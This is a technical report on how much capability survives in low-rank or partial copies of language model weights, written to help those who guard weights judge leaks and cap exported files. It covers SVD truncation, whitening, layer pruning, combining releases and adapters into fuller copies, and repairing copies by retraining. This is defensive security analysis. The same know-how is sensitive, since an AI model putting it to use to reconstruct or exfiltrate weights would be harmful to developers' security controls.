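# How much capability survives in low-rank or partial copies of language model weights

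## What a partial copy is and when it counts as useful

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with all the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A partial copy contains either a cruder version of every weight matrix or exact copies of some matrices and none of the others. People who guard weights need to know how much such a copy can do. Most of the evidence comes from compression research, in which researchers shrink models to make them cheaper to run and then measure what the smaller versions can still do.

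### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers, networks that take text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predict the next one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the network processes each token. An embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the token's row becomes the starting value of a vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the output matrix (often called the "unembedding" matrix) turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities.

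A layer here means a whole block, with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text. It has four main matrices: the query and key matrices settle how much each earlier position counts, and the value and output matrices settle what the layer carries over from it. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, with two large matrices (three in many recent models) and a non-linear function between them. If x is the running vector, one layer does this:

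$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{FeedForward}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so a model still runs when a layer is removed. The next layer receives a vector of the right length, minus one contribution. The output may be poor, though, because training fitted the later layers to what the earlier ones add. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyze the extreme case, a transformer with no layers. It can only predict the next token from the present one, so at best it reproduces how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The embedding and output matrices of a large model capture somewhat less than this on their own, because the large model's layers also supply part of the pair statistics.

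Perplexity is the usual summary of how well a model predicts text. Take the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the negative logarithms over n tokens, and exponentiate:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were picking among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that guesses by spreading probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a perplexity of 100,000. Perplexity is easy to measure, and compression papers rely on it heavily. But it averages over every token in the text, including many easy ones, so we can tell little from a rise from 6 to 8 about which abilities the model has lost.

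### Low-rank copies and copies with parts missing

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, ordered by size. Each piece is one column multiplied by one row, scaled by a positive number, the singular value. A textbook chapter, *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)*, has a small example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix} = 1.5\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\3&3\end{pmatrix} + 0.5\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

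The singular values are √45, about 6.7, and √5, about 2.2. The factors 1.5 and 0.5 are smaller because the matrices they multiply do not have unit size. The number of pieces is the rank, here 2. Dropping the second piece leaves a rank-1 copy with the rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5). By the Eckart–Young theorem, stated in the course notes *Lecture 11* (2018), no other rank-1 matrix is closer to the original. The squares of the copy's entries add up to 45, compared with 50 for the original, so the copy keeps 90% by this measure.

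How useful that 90% is depends on the input. Multiplied by the vector (1, 1), the original and the copy both give (3, 9). Multiplied by (1, −1), the original gives (3, −1) but the copy gives (0, 0). Some compression methods, such as *SVD-LLM* (2024), therefore run calibration text, a sample of ordinary writing, through the full model to see which directions its inputs use before deciding what to drop.

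A low-rank copy of a language model applies the same cut to each weight matrix, which has thousands of rows and columns instead of two. It saves space because each piece is stored as only one column and one row of numbers. How much the copy loses depends on how fast the singular values shrink. Another version of the textbook chapter, also titled *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)*, distinguishes rank from effective rank. The matrix of a photograph usually has full rank, but many of its singular values are small enough to drop without visible harm. The chapter's counterexample is a matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. Its singular values fall slowly, so dropping any piece causes a noticeable loss. The theory does not establish whether a trained weight matrix is more like the photograph or the counterexample.

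The holder of a copy with missing parts has some layers exactly as they were and lacks others. In models that divide the feed-forward part into many alternative sub-networks, called experts, some of the experts may be missing instead. The holder runs the parts that remain and skips the missing ones. Compression researchers remove parts on purpose. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) remove either the layers whose output most resembles their input on calibration text or layers from the end of the model. A copy without its embedding or output matrix, however, cannot run at all until the holder finds a substitute.

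### Retraining, and why the question arises

Either sort of copy can improve with retraining, which covers any training after the cut. Two techniques come up constantly. An adapter is a pair of small matrices that someone trains while the original weights stay frozen. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the common form, and on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, it reduced the number of trainable parameters by as much as 10,000 times. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), slightly simplified, a frozen matrix W with an adapter computes

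$$y = Wx + BAx$$

where A and B are thin, so that their product has low rank. After training, the product BA can go straight into W, and the model runs at its old speed. An adapter is therefore a low-rank matrix too, but it describes a change to the model and not the model itself.

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to a 2006 paper by Buciluă and colleagues. In the standard version, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities over all possible answers, which carry more information than the right answer alone. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) reports a speech recognition experiment in which a model trained on all the available data labelled 58.9% of test audio frames correctly. A model trained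 on 3% of the data reached 44.5% with ordinary labels and 57.0% with probabilities from a teacher that had learned from the full data. Most of what the teacher had learned passed to the student through this small sample. Someone with a partial copy who can still query a strong teacher is thus better placed than someone who has only the partial copy and some text.

The value of a partial copy matters because outsiders sometimes need to work on a model whose weights must stay where they are. A safety researcher may want its activations (the intermediate values it computes) or its gradients (the change that training would make to each weight). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that such access allows the most accurate evaluations but also makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model, a risk that on-site work or a controlled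 interface reduces. Some evaluations need to export very little. In a trial described in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the non-profit OpenMined put an Anthropic model and a confidential biology dataset from the UK AI Safety Institute into a secure enclave, which ran only code that both sides had approved. Research may need to export more. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) puts fine-tuning and interpretability work inside isolated "weight enclaves" with a limit on outbound data, but researchers there will still want to take out results, including gradients, adapters and other files derived from the weights. The limit caps the volume of these files, but the operator has to judge how useful a partial copy they could form together.

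### Three yardsticks

How good a partial copy looks depends on what it is compared with. Compression papers commonly report retention, which is the copy's score divided by the full model's score on the same test. Retention makes bad copies look better than they are on multiple-choice tests, because a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right by guessing.

Random guessing is therefore the second yardstick. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) uses questions with four options, where guessing scores 0.25. A copy that scores 0.32 on such a test is only 0.07 above guessing. On *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), whose questions have three options, the same 0.32 would fall slightly below it. Chance-corrected retention takes the guessing score g away from both the copy's score c and the full model's score f:

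$$\frac{c - g}{f - g}$$

The correction can change the verdict, as these invented scores show.

| Test | Guessing | Full model | Copy | Retention | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 40% | 13% |
| Two options | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 90% | 73% |
| Two options | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 63% | 0% |
| Written answer | about 0 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 40% | 40% |

The copy in the third row has lost all capability, but its reported figure is still 63%. Averaging over several tests hides this problem. The tests often differ in their number of options, so each score has to be corrected for guessing before averaging. Scores on small tests are also noisy. Pure guessing on 100 four-option questions has a standard error of about 0.04, so a score of 0.32 could easily be luck, though not on 1,000 questions.

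Tests differ in what they require of a model, as the last row of the table suggests. Many multiple-choice tests don't require it to write anything. The evaluator adds up the log-probabilities the model gives to each option's tokens and takes the option with the highest total as the answer, often after adjusting for length. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an even easier variant, which compares only the probabilities of the option letters. A damaged model can pass such a test if the right option still scores slightly higher than the others. To write out an answer, the model must produce one acceptable token after another, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. If each token had a 1% chance of ruining the answer, independently of the others, a 200-token answer would survive about 13% of the time.

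The two kinds of test can give different results in practice. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and retrained it briefly on answers that the intact model had written. It kept nearly 90% of its accuracy on tests that involve choosing among given options, but 63.4% on tests that require writing, such as mathematics problems and code. Part of the gap comes from guessing, which raises the first figure but hardly affects the second. If the intact model averaged 0.70 on the seven multiple-choice tests (an assumed figure), correcting for chance would lower the 90% to roughly 82%, which leaves most of the gap. The written tests matter more for judging what someone could do with a copy, because a person who wants working code or a plan needs the model to write it.

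The third yardstick is the best model that the holder could download anyway. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while outsiders can reach a closed-weight model only through an interface. Raschka (2026) compared the two kinds on an index of general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average lag at four months in the first part of 2026. The lag also depends on the ability measured, and Barry found a longer one for cyber capabilities in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

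If lags like these persist, a complete copy of the best released model would stay ahead of free alternatives for roughly three to seven months. A partial copy would stay ahead for less time because it starts out less capable. A copy of an unreleased model would stay ahead longer since, as Raschka points out, laboratories may reach a given score privately well before any public model does.

Suppose the full model scores 0.60 on a written test and the best downloadable model scores 0.50. By this standard, a partial copy is useful on that test only if it keeps more than 83% of the full model's score. A copy that keeps 63% scores 0.38, well below the downloadable model. Retraining may raise its score above 0.50, but the holder could have spent the same effort on the downloadable model, so a fair comparison gives both the same amount of retraining.

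## Counting how much of the model a partial copy contains

Anyone who knows the shapes of a model's matrices can calculate, without running the model, what share of its parameters a partial copy contains. That share can differ from the share of the model's abilities that the copy keeps, by an amount that depends partly on the singular values that training produced.

### The size of a low-rank copy

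A matrix with m rows and n columns holds mn numbers. Each piece of a low-rank copy takes m + n numbers, with the singular value multiplied into either the column or the row. Stored this way, as two thin matrices called factors, a rank-r copy takes r(m + n) numbers. It is smaller than the original only if

$$r < \frac{mn}{m+n}$$

For a square matrix, this break-even rank is half the side length. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dobi-SVD* that at least half of the matrix's singular values must be removed before the factors save any space.

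The two factors hold more numbers than the copy strictly needs. In a matrix of rank r, some r of the rows are enough to build all the others. One could store those r rows in full, which takes rn numbers, and then r coefficients for each of the other m − r rows:

$$rn + r(m-r) = r(m+n-r)$$

This total is the copy's degrees of freedom, the number of values that can be chosen freely when making a matrix of rank r. For small r it is almost the same as r(m + n). At the break-even rank of a square matrix, the factors contain as many numbers as the original, but the copy has only three quarters as many degrees of freedom as the original. Anyone who caps the size of outgoing files should use the smaller count, because someone who packs the copy carefully could shrink it to that size.

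LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023, is a standard test case in compression papers. Each of its 32 layers has four attention matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 and three feed-forward matrices of 4,096 × 11,008, so there are 224 matrices in all. The break-even ranks are 2,048 for the attention matrices and about 2,985 for the feed-forward ones. Together the layers hold

$$32 \times (4 \times 4{,}096^2 + 3 \times 4{,}096 \times 11{,}008) \approx 6.48 \text{ billion}$$

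numbers, and a rank-64 copy of every matrix holds

$$32 \times 64 \times (4 \times 8{,}192 + 3 \times 15{,}104) \approx 160 \text{ million}$$

or 2.5% of the layer weights. Each further unit of rank, added to all 224 matrices, costs about 2.5 million numbers.

| Rank of every matrix | Singular values kept | Numbers in the factors | Share of layer weights | Share of degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
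| 64 | 1.6% | 160 million | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 256 | 6.3% | 640 million | 9.9% | 9.7% |
| 1,024 | 25% | 2.56 billion | 39.5% | 35.9% |
| 2,048 | 50% | 5.12 billion | 79.0% | 64.5% |

Compression papers usually start from the other end, with a compression ratio, the share of parameters removed. Safari and Hutter (2026), in *SVD-Surgeon*, give the conversion. To remove a share ρ of an m × n matrix's parameters, keep rank

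$$r = (1-\rho)\,\frac{mn}{m+n}$$

Removing 20% of a square matrix's parameters therefore leaves 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of its singular values. In LLaMA-7B, that means 1,638 of 4,096 for an attention matrix. The longer feed-forward matrices keep more, about 2,388 of 4,096. A "20% compressed" model has thus lost far more than 20% of its singular values, which matters when someone uses such a result to judge a leak described by its rank. Papers also define "compression ratio" differently. Wang and colleagues use it for the share kept and Safari and Hutter for the share removed, so 0.4 in the first paper is equivalent to 0.6 in the second.

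Ranks can differ between matrices. In *Zero Sum SVD*, Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2026) choose which singular components to drop across the whole model at once, so some matrices keep many more than others. The size is then the sum of r(m + n) over all matrices, each with its own r, so an average rank is not enough to compute it.

These counts also do not translate directly into bytes. In *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, Mingxue Xu (2026) estimates that a weight stored in the common 16-bit format carries only about 10 to 12 bits of information. Lossless compression could therefore fit at least a third more weights into a file of the same size, and rounding the weights to fewer bits would fit even more.

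### Why the share of squared norm misleads

The Eckart–Young theorem holds for every rank, not just rank 1: among all matrices of rank r, the sum of the r largest pieces is the closest to the original. Closeness here means the squared differences between entries, added up. If the singular values are σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_q, where q is the smaller of m and n, the copy keeps this share of the squared norm (the sum of the squared entries):

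$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_q^2}$$

The share of the squared norm that a copy keeps can overstate how much of the matrix's content it has. Take a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1. The squares add up to 199, and the largest singular value contributes 100, so a rank-1 copy keeps about half the squared norm. But the copy responds to only one of the 100 input directions and gives zero for any input at right angles to it. If the model stores a distinction along each direction, the copy loses 99 of the 100 distinctions.

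Two summary statistics in the literature treat this matrix very differently. Stable rank divides the total squared norm by the largest squared singular value, which gives 199/100, or about 2. Effective rank first turns the singular values into shares of their sum, p₁, p₂ and so on, and then computes

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

which comes to about 88. A report that a model's matrices have a stable rank of 2 is therefore compatible with nearly all their directions being in use. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) prefers effective rank for this reason, and because it better predicts how far one can cut a matrix in practice.

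A partial copy can keep most of the squared norm of the weight changes made in training and still lose nearly all of the accuracy. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Yongzhong Xu, 2026) reports an experiment on transformers with 0.3 to 2.2 million parameters, trained to do arithmetic modulo 97. Xu cut the change that training had made to each matrix down to a lower rank. Rank 50 kept about 88% of the squared norm of these changes, but accuracy stayed at about 1%, the level of guessing, and began to recover only around rank 80 to 100. Changes whose spectra have nearly the same shape can also lose very different amounts of accuracy from the same cut. At rank 64, the smallest model scored 67% or 3.5%, depending on weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights toward zero, although the spectra were almost the same shape. Exact arithmetic is probably an extreme case, since a slightly wrong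 answer counts as wrong, and language models are thousands of times larger.

Abbasi and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that accounts for the layer's inputs. Their method multiplies W by a matrix S computed from the inputs that calibration text produces, truncates the product WS, and then undoes the multiplication. The squared error in the layer's outputs on that text then equals the sum of the squared singular values dropped from WS, and no other copy of the same rank has a smaller error. The result has the same rank and size as a plain truncation of W, so the count is the same for a copy made with calibration text and a worse one made without it.

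### The spectra of trained models

Published figures can make trained matrices look highly compressible. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) analyzed 11 models in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* and found that about 1,509 of the 4,096 singular values in LLaMA-7B's query matrices hold 88.7% of the squared norm. *VeFA* (2025) reports that the top two thirds of directions hold over 99% in three older models, including GPT-2 Medium, and treats the rest as close to numerical noise.

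A matrix of random numbers gives a baseline for these figures, because its singular values are also unequal. The Marchenko–Pastur law implies that in a square random matrix, the top 1,509 of 4,096 singular values hold 78% of the squared norm, and the top two thirds hold 97%. Training has made the query matrices' singular values fall off only slightly faster than this, so the 99% in *VeFA* is weak evidence that the tail is empty. The attention-output matrices of LLaMA-7B are closer still to random. Their top 1,398 singular values hold 79.7% of the squared norm, compared with 75% for a random matrix.

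The spectrum also has no natural cutoff. *SMoA* (2026) describes pretrained matrices as long-tailed and numerically close to full rank, meaning their singular values decline gradually and few are near zero. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracked the attention matrices of a 12-layer model through 30,000 training steps, and the smallest singular value did not collapse to zero in any of them. A trained weight matrix has something in common with both examples from the SVD textbook, the photograph and the triangle of ones, because it has a few large singular values and a long tail that cannot be dropped without losing information.

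Noise would also produce a tail, so researchers test whether the tail carries learned information by deleting parts of the spectrum and measuring the model's performance. Dewage and colleagues set a threshold at roughly the largest singular value they would expect from noise. When they deleted everything above it from the attention matrices of Mistral-7B, the model's accuracy fell to chance. They then deleted an equal number of randomly chosen values from below the threshold in LLaMA-2-7B. Its score fell from 0.760 to 0.710 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, and from 0.458 to 0.329 on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Both tests have four options per question, so chance-corrected retention was 90% on HellaSwag and 38% on MMLU. This was a single random draw, but the difference is large, and it suggests that the tail holds a good deal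 of the model's knowledge and less of its general language ability. *Beyond Variance* (2026) reports the same pattern with ordinary SVD compression, which preserved grammar and lost factual recall.

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, divided the singular values of Pythia, a model with 410 million parameters, into tenths by size. They deleted one tenth at a time from all matrices of one type and measured the rise in perplexity. Deleting the largest tenth raised perplexity most in every type. In the query, key and value matrices, the rise shrank steadily as the deleted values got smaller. But in two feed-forward matrices, deleting the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than deleting a tenth from the middle. Researchers have traced much factual knowledge to the feed-forward parts, but *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles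 and Selective Task Performance* (2026) notes that their work does not establish which singular values hold it.

Staats and colleagues also found that the smallest singular values (the tail) become important late in training. They fine-tuned BERT, an older text-classification model, to answer yes/no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth of singular values before fine-tuning made no measurable difference to final accuracy, but deleting them afterwards lowered it sharply. They suggest that cutting a model's tail could also erase its alignment, the training that makes it behave as its developer intends. They did not test this, and BERT is very different from a modern chatbot. If they are right, a low-rank copy would first lose some of its later training, including refusals of harmful requests.

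Newer architectures need separate treatment. In LLaMA-3-8B, groups of query heads share one key head and one value head, so the key and value matrices are each a quarter the size of the query matrix. Dewage and colleagues deleted about 219 of the 1,024 singular values in each value matrix, all below their line, and MMLU fell from 0.660 to 0.254, about the score expected from random guessing. Deleting nearly seven times as many from the output matrices lowered MMLU by only 0.054. The average rank of a copy can therefore hide severe damage to one type of matrix.

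Spectra alone do not yet reliably predict how a copy will score. Mingxue Xu compressed Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with four SVD methods and looked for formulas that use statistics such as stable rank to predict the loss of accuracy. For each method and type of matrix, the best formula's predictions had a correlation of between 0.23 and 0.89 with the held-out results, based on only 16 to 26 data points.

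### The effect of the optimizer

Most of these findings come from models trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which were long the standard optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes). Both scale each entry of a matrix separately. Muon, a newer optimizer that some large models now use, works on the whole matrix and makes all the singular values of each update equal. The singular values of the trained weights might then end up similar in size too, in which case a low-rank copy would contain less of the model.

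*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports more evenly spread spectra under Muon than under Adam throughout training. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) reports that AdamW collapsed the stable rank of a small language model while Muon preserved it, though AdamW caused no such collapse in a small vision model. Warmup, an initial period of training in which the step size gradually increases, also affects rank. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) reports that AdamW ends with higher-rank weights when training includes it.

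The effect looks modest in larger models. In *NuMuon*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 16.8 billion tokens with each optimizer. Muon's feed-forward matrices had a somewhat higher stable rank than AdamW's, but it was still far below the maximum. The same was true of Moonlight and Kimi K2, two large models whose developers had used Muon. One dominant singular value can keep stable rank low, so the compression results are more informative. Dolatabadi and colleagues removed 40% of the parameters from 1.8-billion-parameter models. With the method of *SVD-LLM*, the AdamW model averaged 42.1% on seven tests and the Muon model 39.5%. With *Dobi-SVD*, the Muon model did better, averaging 45.3% to the AdamW model's 43.8%. On this evidence, Muon doesn't protect a model against low-rank copying at moderate ranks, although the Muon models did deteriorate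 quickly when more parameters were removed.

Developers can also train models to be easier to compress. *NuMuon* is a version of Muon that restricts the rank of each update so that the finished model compresses better, and after the same 40% cut its model averaged about 49% with either method. The penalty in *Spectral Weight Decay* cut the average effective rank of a 257-million-parameter model by a factor of 2.17 and raised its validation loss by only 1.1%. A laboratory that adopts such methods to make its models cheaper to run also makes a low-rank copy of them more valuable. Whoever guards a model can compute its singular values, and should do that instead of guessing from the optimizer how well it compresses.

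### Adding up releases, layers and embeddings

Limiting the rank of each release does not limit the total released, because releases can be combined. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, a standard result that Abbasi and colleagues use in their method. The combined copy reaches that maximum when the releases don't overlap, and has lower rank when they do. Ten releases of rank 64 can combine into one copy of rank 640. In LLaMA-7B, 64 such releases could reproduce every matrix in full, though each contains only 2.5% of the layer weights. An operator who keeps a record of everything released can compute the rank of the combination, and without that record should assume the full sum.

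Adapters need their own entry in that record. An adapter is only a change to a matrix, so it adds nothing to a copy of the original weights. But someone who already has the model that the adapter modifies can combine the two into a complete copy of the fine-tuned model. For LLaMA-7B, whose weights are public, a rank-16 adapter on all 224 matrices has about 40 million numbers.

Counting whole layers is simpler. The embedding and output matrices should be counted separately from the layers, since every copy needs them whichever layers it has. LLaMA-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each of these matrices holds 32,000 × 4,096, or about 131 million, of the model's 6.74 billion parameters.

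| Part of LLaMA-7B | Numbers | Share of the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding matrix | 131 million | 1.9% |
| Output matrix | 131 million | 1.9% |
| Attention part of one layer | 67 million | 1.0% |
| Feed-forward part of one layer | 135 million | 2.0% |
| One whole layer | 202 million | 3.0% |
| Eight whole layers | 1.62 billion | 24.0% |
| Rank-64 copy of all 32 layers | 160 million | 2.4% |

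The share of parameters in the embeddings varies widely between models. Qwen2.5-0.5B is a small model with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, and a single matrix that serves as both embedding and output makes up more than a quarter of its parameters. A partial copy with 30% of the weights of such a model might contain almost none of its layers.

A copy can also combine whole layers with low-rank versions of others. Eight whole layers of LLaMA-7B plus rank-64 versions of the other 24 come to about 1.74 billion numbers, or 27% of the layer weights. A rank-81 copy of all 32 layers is about the same size as one whole layer, so size alone is no reason to prefer either.

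## Estimating what a low-rank copy can do

A low-rank copy of LLaMA-7B with 20% of its parameters removed can be usable or worthless, depending on how its maker chose what to drop. The intact model has a perplexity of 5.68 on WikiText-2, a test set of Wikipedia articles. *SVD-LLM* reports a perplexity of 20,061 after plain truncation of the weights and 7.94 after truncation that takes the model's inputs into account. Because the two copies are the same size, someone guarding the weights can't judge what a leaked copy can do from its rank alone.

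### Why plain truncation fails

Plain truncation minimizes the error in each weight matrix W, but the model only uses W multiplied by its inputs. Some input coordinates are far larger than others, and many are correlated. A component of W with a small singular value can therefore matter a great deal if the inputs are large in its direction.

Suppose a matrix doubles its first input and passes on its second unchanged, and the second input is typically ten times as large as the first:

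$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad XX^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&100\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal of XXᵀ holds the sum of squares of each input coordinate over the text. Plain truncation to rank 1 keeps the singular value 2 and drops the 1, which preserves 80% of the squared norm of W. The squared outputs add up to 4 for the first coordinate and 100 for the second, so the copy keeps only 4 out of 104, or about 4%, of the squared norm of the outputs. A rank-1 copy that kept the component with singular value 1 instead would have kept 96% of it.

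In a real model the damage starts in the first layers. *AA-SVD* (Sinha and Fleuret, 2026) compared each layer's outputs in the original LLaMA-7B with those in a plainly truncated copy with 20% removed. From the start, the copy's outputs were almost at right angles to the original's, so the later layers received vectors that hardly resembled those they had been trained on.

### The whitening step

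The remedy in *SVD-LLM* is the input-aware truncation that Abbasi and colleagues also use, and a short derivation shows why it works. The aim is to find the rank-r matrix W′ with the smallest error in the outputs. With ‖·‖² for the sum of squared entries and tr for the sum of the diagonal, the output error is

$$\|WX - W'X\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\left[(W-W')\,XX^\top (W-W')^\top\right]$$

The calibration text enters only through XXᵀ, a square matrix with one row per input coordinate. A standard routine, Cholesky factorization, splits it into SSᵀ, where S has zeros above its diagonal. Substituting this gives

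$$\operatorname{tr}\left[(W-W')\,SS^\top (W-W')^\top\right] = \|WS - W'S\|^2$$

This is an ordinary distance between two matrices, so the Eckart–Young theorem applies: the best rank-r approximation of WS is its own truncation. The maker of the copy decomposes WS into pieces with singular values σᵢ, keeps the r largest, and multiplies by S⁻¹ to get back to the original coordinates:

$$WS = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad W' = \left(\sum_{i \le r} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top\right) S^{-1}$$

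Multiplying W′ by S cancels the S⁻¹, so the difference between WS and W′S is just the dropped pieces. The pieces are at right angles to one another, and their squares add up without cross terms:

$$\|WX - W'X\|^2 = \sum_{i>r} \sigma_i^2$$

In the small example, S has 1 and 10 on its diagonal and WS has 2 and 10, so the order of importance is now reversed. Truncation drops the 2, and multiplying by S⁻¹ restores the second diagonal entry to its original 1. The squared output error is 4, the square of the dropped singular value.

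The step is called whitening because the rescaled inputs S⁻¹X resemble white noise, in which every coordinate has the same strength and no two are correlated. An earlier method, ASVD, adjusts for the strength of each coordinate but not for the correlations, so its singular values don't reliably rank the pieces by how much output error dropping them would cause. In one example from *SVD-LLM*, dropping a singular value of 0.1 under ASVD causes an output error of 1.1, while dropping one of 0.9 causes an error of 0.7.

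The guarantee holds for one matrix at a time, on the calibration text, with the inputs that the intact model would supply. In a finished copy, the earlier layers are damaged too, so each later matrix receives somewhat different inputs. At 40% removal and above, *SVD-LLM* therefore adds a second step that goes through the layers in order and refits one of each matrix's two factors to the inputs it will receive in the copy. Both steps together took 15 minutes on a single A100 GPU for LLaMA-7B, so the computing time would not deter anyone who has the full model.

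### What whitened copies of LLaMA-7B can do

The figures below come from the 2024 preprint of *SVD-LLM*. The version published at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, uses a different refitting step and a different selection of models, so its numbers may differ. Perplexities are measured on WikiText-2. Accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice tests of common sense, school science and arithmetic.

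| Parameters removed | Singular values kept (square matrix) | Perplexity, plain SVD | Perplexity, whitened | Perplexity, whitened and retrained with adapters | Accuracy, whitened | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 5.68 | 5.68 | – | 0.52 | 100% |
| 20% | 40% | 20,061 | 7.94 | 7.78 | 0.44 | 61% |
| 30% | 35% | 13,103 | 9.56 | 9.14 | 0.40 | 42% |
| 40% | 30% | 52,489 | 13.11 | 10.65 | 0.37 | 27% |
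| 50% | 25% | 131,715 | 23.97 | 13.26 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 60% | 20% | 105,474 | 42.30 | 17.93 | 0.31 | 0% |
| 70% | 15% | – | 185 | 28.45 | – | – |
| 80% | 10% | – | 819 | 33.19 | – | – |

The last column is calculated from the published averages after subtracting the average score from guessing. That score is 0.314, because two of the tests have two options per question, four have four, and one has five. Subtracting it from the averages is more stable here than correcting each test separately, because the intact model is barely above guessing on two of them. Without the subtraction, retention for the copy at 60% removed would still be 60%.

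The plain SVD column shows only that the copy has collapsed. Several entries exceed 32,000, the perplexity of a uniform guess over LLaMA-7B's vocabulary. The drop from 20,061 to 13,103 when more of the model is removed is meaningless because the copy has already collapsed.

The whitened perplexities look better than they should because the calibration text came from the same collection of Wikipedia articles as the test text. At 20% removed, perplexity rose by 40% on WikiText-2 but more than doubled on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, from 7.34 to 15.84. At 60% removed, it reached 246.89 on C4. Calibrating the 20% copy on C4 lowered its perplexity there to 13.77 but raised it to 8.62 on WikiText-2. A copy probably keeps more of the abilities that its calibration text exercises.

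Reported perplexities for heavy cuts also vary between papers. At 60% removal, whitening without the refitting step gives 66.62. *Beyond Uniform SVD* (2025) reran the method and got 72.9, and Abbasi and colleagues list 53.74. At 20% removal, all of these sources give about 7.9. This variation alone could easily make a perplexity estimate for a heavily cut copy wrong by a factor of nearly two.

The preprint also includes short samples of the copies' output, which show that a copy can still produce fluent text after it has lost factual accuracy. In response to a question about what the universe is, the copy with 20% of its parameters removed generated a description of a system of planets, adding that our nine planets have nine planets. Output from the copy with half its parameters removed included the claim that the universe had been stable for around 8 million years. Even with 60% removed,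 the sentences were complete and grammatical, though that copy's test scores were at the level of guessing. A guard who evaluates a leaked copy by chatting with it for a few minutes could easily overrate it.

Retraining with adapters helped most where the damage was worst. It lowered perplexity by only 2% with 20% removed, but from 819 to 33.19 with 80% removed. ASVD's copies recovered even more, with perplexity falling from 15,358 to 21.83 at 50% removed. A very high perplexity before retraining is therefore weak evidence that a copy can't be repaired. But the preprint reports no test accuracy after adapter training, and its sample from the 80% copy suggests that low perplexity can mislead here too. When asked what an AI assistant is responsible for, the copy replied with marketing phrases about learning and adapting.

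A rank-64 copy of every matrix is far outside the measured range. It keeps 1.6% of the singular values in a square matrix of LLaMA-7B, compared with 10% for the most heavily cut copy in the table. As it stands, such a copy is almost certainly useless, however its maker chose which pieces to keep.

### Why a holder cannot whiten a raw copy

Whitening needs the complete matrix W. Suppose the leak consists of the r largest pieces of W itself, which add up to a matrix Wᵣ. The holder could run some text through the copy and compute an S, but WᵣS already has rank r, so truncating it to rank r changes nothing and multiplying by S⁻¹ gives Wᵣ back. Part of what whitening would have kept is in the difference between W and Wᵣ, which the holder doesn't have. In the two-input example, the holder has the 2 and a zero where the 1 used to be, and rescaling can't recover the 1. The holder's S would also be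 inaccurate, because the damaged early layers feed the wrong inputs to the later ones.

The holder can train the copy. Sinha and Fleuret measured how well this works when the outputs of the intact model's layers are available as targets. They applied plain truncation to the matrices of LLaMA-7B and trained each layer in turn to reproduce those outputs on 256 samples of text.

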